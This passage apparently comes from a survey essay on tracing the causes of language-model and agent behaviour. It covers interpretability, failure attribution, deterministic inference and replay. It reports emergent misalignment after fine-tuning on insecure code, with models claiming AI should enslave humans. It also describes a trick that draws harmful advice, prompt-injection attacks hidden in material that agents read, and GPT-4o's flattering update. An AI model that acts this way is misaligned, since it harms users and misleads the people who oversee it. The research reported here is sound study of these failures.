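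That is a convincing explanation of one answer, but the method often fails. Anthropic's researchers said it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a smaller model, the version built from features matched the original's prediction only about half the time. The graphs include error terms for whatever the features miss, and they don't explain why the model attended to some words and not others. People also had to work out by hand what each feature was for. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated that step in *ADAG* and found groups of features behind a trick that made Llama 3.1 8B give harmful advice.

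Other researchers divide up the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split a language model with 67 million weights into simple parts, only a few of which should matter for any one input. To check this, their method removes the supposedly irrelevant parts in whatever combination does the most damage. This is a much harder test than removing them all at once, because removing two parts together may hide the distortion that removing either one alone would cause. The team understood the parts well enough to change by hand how the model predicts emotions. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied a related method to Qwen-3-8B, which is over a hundred times larger.

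It may be easier to train models that people can understand in the first place. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. Their circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Removing a circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient. These results count against Wolfram's doubt that training for understandable systems would help, but so far only for simple tasks.

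*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls mechanistic interpretability "largely a qualitative science" that relies on human judgement. Anthropic's figure of a quarter, for example, is the share of prompts for which the researchers themselves were satisfied. It doesn't mean that they could explain a quarter of everything the model does.

### Why training on bad code changed a model's conduct

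Researchers can sometimes find the cause of a surprising trait without understanding most of the model. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked it eight selected questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were malicious or hostile to people, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. The researchers called this behaviour emergent misalignment.

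*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The educational case shows that insecure code alone doesn't cause the change. It also matters whether the person receiving the code wanted an example of a flaw or will be harmed by it.

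A few months later, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause by comparing the model's internal features before and after fine-tuning. One feature that had become more active normally responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers rarer. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour. Anna Soligo and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity in one misaligned model and found that removing the same pattern from other misaligned models, trained on different data, reduced their misalignment.

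The proposed explanation is that the model had learned from its initial training text to imitate many kinds of people. Somebody who secretly gives others unsafe code is probably malicious, so fine-tuning strengthened the model's imitation of malicious people, and this affected its answers on every subject. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes fine-tuning as eroding the model's earlier safety training. Both could be true, but erosion can't fully explain the behaviour, because strengthening one feature made a model give malicious answers without any fine-tuning on bad code.

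These experiments give a good causal explanation but only a small part of a mechanism. They don't show how the feature turns a question about boredom into a dangerous suggestion, or why most of the answers remained harmless. Nor do they show why training strengthened a general persona when a narrow habit of writing unsafe code would have fitted the examples just as well. Missing records needn't prevent researchers from finding out, because they can repeat the fine-tuning on an open model and save the weights at every step. They could then measure when the persona and the narrow habit each grow, as Nanda and colleagues did with memorisation and the five dials.

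## Language-model agents: finding the cause in their records

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model inside a program that carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as searching the web or issuing a refund. The program feeds the results back to the model, which then generates the next action. This can repeat for hundreds of steps. When a run ends badly, people usually start by examining its record rather than the model's weights.

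### What the record holds

Suppose a shop uses an agent to compensate customers for late deliveries. Its record might contain the following:

| Entry | Example | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| instructions and messages | "Compensate customers whose orders arrived late" | which words affected the next action |
| tool call | refund €12 for order 417 | the actions the model nearly chose instead |
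| result | "refund accepted" | other changes in the shop's database |
| written reasoning | "This order was four days late" | whether the model relied on that fact |

These records are much easier to read than a list of processor instructions, so they can seem more complete than they are. For *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, Zhuo and Liu (2026) collected 408 of them from an agent that explored real software projects to answer questions about their code. The agent ran on four models and had to write a short reason before each action. The records show where each model looked, what it noted and when it stopped, but Zhuo and Liu conclude that the records don't show why a model preferred one file, hypothesis or conclusion to another.

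When the agent had to finish within 12 turns, GPT-4.1's average time per turn rose from about 5 seconds to more than 15. The model may have been doing more work, or OpenAI's servers may have been slow, and the records are consistent with both explanations. The models also explored the same project in different ways but often reached similar conclusions. They may have understood the code, or remembered it from training, since the projects included well-known ones such as Flask. A researcher could test this by changing the code so that the remembered answers would be wrong.

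The written reasoning doesn't reliably fill these gaps. Zhuo and Liu cite research in which altering the steps of a model's reasoning sometimes left its answer unchanged. If the shop's agent writes that it is giving a refund because the order was late, someone can test this by changing the delivery date in the record so that the order was on time, then letting the agent continue from there. If it still gives the refund, the lateness made no difference.

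### Why the same prompt gives different answers

That test is informative only if the agent would have acted the same way again with the original date, and language models often respond differently to the same prompt. At each step, a model gives a score to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software normally picks at random among the high-scoring tokens. At a setting called temperature zero, it always picks the highest-scoring one, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time.

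Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a 2025 experiment in which a language model gave different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. The researchers sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed in naming Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

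The variation comes from rounding, because the order in which a computer adds rounded numbers can affect the total. A computer that kept only three digits would get two answers to the same sum:

```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4   →   100 + 0.4   →   100
100 + (0.4 + 0.4)   →   100 + 0.8   →   101
```

The order in which numbers are added depends on the batch size, meaning how many requests the server handles together. In a large batch, each of the processor cores, which calculate side by side, can add up the numbers for one request by itself. In a small batch that would leave some cores idle, so the server may divide each sum among several cores and combine the parts at the end. A common explanation was that the order varies because cores finish at unpredictable times. But the calculations that produce a model's answers normally use a fixed order for a given batch size, and when the researchers repeated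 one such calculation 1,000 times on the same data, the result never changed.

The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Its effect on the scores is usually tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks. The model then generates all the later tokens from a different text.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size. All 1,000 answers then came out identical. The change slowed the software. In a test with a smaller model, the usual software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, while the faster of two repeatable versions took 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another program for running language models, built on this work.

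The behaviour therefore looked random only because part of the environment record was missing. If the calculations are repeatable, an engineer who has the weights, the full text of a run and the same hardware and software can recompute every number inside the model. If the software picked tokens at random, the engineer also needs the random seed.

### Naming the decisive step

An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point where it fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can instead carry on and deliver a wrong result many steps after the bad decision that caused it. Researchers call the search for that decision "failure attribution".

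In 2025 Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this task. It contains failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. One agent might plan while another searches the web and a third writes code. People read the runs and marked which agent made the decisive error and at which step. In their tests, language models named the right agent at most 53.5% of the time and the right step at most 14.2% of the time.

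The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Suppose someone asks a team of agents for a city's population in 2020, and this happens:

1. The planner tells the searcher to find the city's population, but doesn't mention the year.
2. The searcher returns the figure for 2010.
3. The checker approves it.

Correcting any of these steps would probably have saved the run. The decisive error is the planner's vague instruction if that counts as a mistake, and otherwise the searcher's choice of year. One annotator may think a planner should always give the year, while another thinks a competent searcher would have asked. Annotators also have to guess what the agents would have done after a correction, because nobody repeated the run. Annotators can therefore agree about everything that happened and still disagree about the decisive error.

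The definition must also limit what counts as a correction. If any message counted, someone could repair almost every run by writing the right answer into step 1.

Newer models do much better on this benchmark. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tried twelve of them on its two kinds of run and got these best results:

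| Kind of run | Average length | Naming the agent | Naming the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| automatically generated | 9 steps | 66.7% (Claude Opus 5) | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) |
| hand-crafted | 29 steps | 82.1% (Claude Opus 5) | 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.8) |

The last figure is 11 of 28 runs, so small differences between models mean little. But even the best model identified the wrong step in most of the longer runs.

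Zheng and colleagues also found that small models contain information they don't use in their answers. When asked directly, Qwen 2.5 7B found the decisive step in at most 14.3% of the automatically generated runs. A simple formula applied to the model's internal activity found it in 47.6%. The formula was trained on runs with known answers, so its accuracy may partly reflect where annotators tend to place mistakes. But the researchers then identified attention heads that tended to focus on the decisive step, and passed the step those heads selected to the heads that write the answer. This raised the model's own accuracy to 30.2%, so it could use at least some of the information.

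Models trained for failure attribution can do better still. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) report 81.0% for agents and 63.3% for steps, though on a different benchmark.

High scores can be misleading if a benchmark has a simple pattern. On some collections of failed runs, a program that always names the last step as the cause is right 67–96% of the time (Naagarajan and Streif, cited in *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis, 2026). The benchmark *Who&When Pro* avoids relying on annotators' judgement. Its makers exactly replayed the beginning of successful runs, inserted an error in each and let the run fail, which produced 12,326 failures with known causes. However, natural mistakes may be harder to find than inserted ones.

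### Testing a diagnosis by running it

Canale and Soulis test whether a diagnosis actually repairs the run. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents running on small models issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock levels. They collected 62 runs in which an agent had failed at a task it failed repeatedly. Then they gave the complete record of each failure to 13 stronger models, and tested every diagnosis in the same way:

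1. The model picks one step and one action to replace the original.
2. The computer restores the shop to its state just before that step and carries out the new action.
3. The original agent continues from there five times.
4. The computer does the same with the original action, to find out how often the agent would have recovered anyway.
5. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

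The computer removes or shortens free text in the replacement, so a model can't use it to advise the agent or write out the solution.

In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for several late deliveries, and its final email was missing or incomplete. The models' suggestions included these:

| Suggested change | Successes with the change | Successes with the original action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
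| step 43: send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| step 34: look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| step 42: refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Changes at two different steps repaired the run, although one worked more reliably. This is good evidence that some disagreements between annotators are not caused by carelessness. At step 42, restarting the agent without changing anything was often enough for it to succeed, and the proposed refund prevented that, which is why the comparison with the original action matters.

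Grok 4.7 had the highest score, raising the agents' success rate by 51.3 percentage points across all 62 failures, but the differences between the 13 models were too small to rank them reliably. There were five failures that no model repaired. These may need more than one change, so the result doesn't mean that they can't be explained.

A successful repair also doesn't necessarily correct the original mistake. A good email at step 43 can make up for something the agent overlooked at step 34. Canale and Soulis accept this and claim only to measure whether an intervention works. Showing that it works gives a causal explanation of what changed the outcome, but finding out how the trouble began requires looking at earlier steps.

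Some models also watched the runs as they unfolded, without knowing how the runs would end. GPT-6.1 Sol's interventions raised the success rate of the failing runs by 45.2 points when it had the complete record, but by only 30.6 when it had to intervene during the run. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two conditions. Explaining a failure afterwards is therefore sometimes easier than recognising it in time.

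### Restoring an agent in the middle of a run

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that reading a record can't establish which earlier event caused a later one. It says researchers who suspect a cause in an agent's history should test it by restoring the agent to that point, changing only the suspected cause, and letting the agent continue.

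Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues placed the same wrong statement in a record either as the model's own thought or as something from another source, such as a user or a tool. Models explicitly corrected the statement 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from another source. Someone who looked only at the statement's wording would have missed the effect of its apparent source.

Restoring an agent exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of 24 states in a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random. To keep the test simple, they used a fixed program instead of a language model to choose the actions. They restored each snapshot five times with the same random seed, and the five copies always matched each other. But the copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when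 tools failed 20% of the time.

The snapshots didn't record how far the program had got in its sequence of random numbers. Suppose the seed gives the sequence 8, 3, 5, 1, and the original run has already used the first two numbers. Its next number is 5, but a restored copy that starts the sequence again gets 8. All the copies have the same error, so comparing them with one another doesn't reveal it. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position as well, every restored run matched the original.

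The task ended the same way in every case, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem. Canale and Soulis avoid this problem because their simulated shop has no random events, and they also check that replaying the earlier actions reproduces every recorded result exactly.

### Looking for patterns across thousands of runs

A company whose agents complete thousands of tasks a day can't investigate each failure like this. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) automate a method that social scientists use to analyse interviews. Language models label what happens at each point in a run, with a short quotation as evidence, and then group similar labels into categories. This is repeated with new batches of runs until hardly any new categories appear. Each category is linked to its quotations, so people can check where it came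 from.

The researchers applied the method to more than 7,500 runs. On three sets of runs that experts had already analysed, it found 73–91% of the types of failure the experts had identified. It also found types the experts had not listed, such as announcing a change of plan and never carrying it out. It was less successful at explaining individual failures. On one of the three sets, its categories covered only 58% of the reasons that experts had given for particular runs. The researchers used another language model to assess these matches, so the figures depend partly on that model's accuracy.

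A common pattern isn't necessarily a cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp studied a benchmark in which attackers try to make agents do something unsafe by hiding instructions in material the agents read. About 85% of the successful attacks arrived in responses from online services, but this doesn't show that such services are especially dangerous, because the benchmark's designers had used that route in about 85% of the tasks. After adjusting for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, Pakhomov and Nijkamp could not tell whether the route made any difference. Patterns like this are useful for deciding what to test, as statistical debugging is for simulations.

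### When the cause lies in training

Some of a model's habits have causes that no record of its runs could contain. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and in May published an account of what had gone wrong.

The update combined several changes to the model's training, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. The update did well in the company's usual tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off,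 but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release was specifically for flattery.

The excessive flattery appeared with the update and went away when OpenAI restored an earlier version, so there is little doubt that the update caused it. The explanation in terms of rewards is plausible but less certain. OpenAI wrote only that each change may have played a part, and its account doesn't describe retraining the model without the user ratings, or without any of the other changes. Such retraining would test the explanation, so the limit is a practical one. Only OpenAI could overcome it, because outsiders don't have the training data or the unreleased versions.

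### Better records

Developers could remove many of these obstacles by recording more. To make a run repeatable, they would have to save the exact version of the model, all its instructions, the software and hardware it ran on, the state of every tool, and the position in each sequence of random numbers. Their software would also have to do its calculations in an order that doesn't depend on other users' requests. To trace habits that come from training, they would need to keep earlier versions of the model and a list of what changed between them.

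People who use a model on another company's servers can't do most of this, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact replay may be unavailable. They can instead continue a run many times with the suspected cause and many times without it, then compare how often the failure occurs. If it occurs in 40 of 50 continuations with the suspected cause and 5 of 50 without it, they have good evidence that the suspected cause makes the failure more likely, though they still can't be sure it caused the failure in the original run.

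Records also need to describe events in terms that people can use. *Making Software Meaningful* (Meng, Namazov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the events in a log seldom match actions a user would recognise. An engineer may need elaborate searches to find out how often people use a feature. The paper proposes that the interface, the code and the log all use the same list of actions, and that each action have a rule stating which facts must be true before it happens and which become true afterwards. Logging in, for instance, requires a matching name and password. The paper also proposes holding AI agents to a written code of conduct that defines their intended behaviour.

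For the shop's agent, one clause might allow a refund only if the order arrived late and nobody has refunded it already. If the log linked every refund to that clause and to the facts that satisfied it, a manager could find an improper refund without reading the whole log. The surrounding program would have to check those facts itself, because the model's citation of a clause is no more reliable than the rest of its written reasoning.

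Even a perfect log of this kind would show only that the agent was allowed to act. If two customers qualify and the shop has money for one refund, the clause permits either choice, so it doesn't explain why the model picked one over the other. To find out, someone would have to change details of the two cases and run the agent again, or study what happened inside the model.
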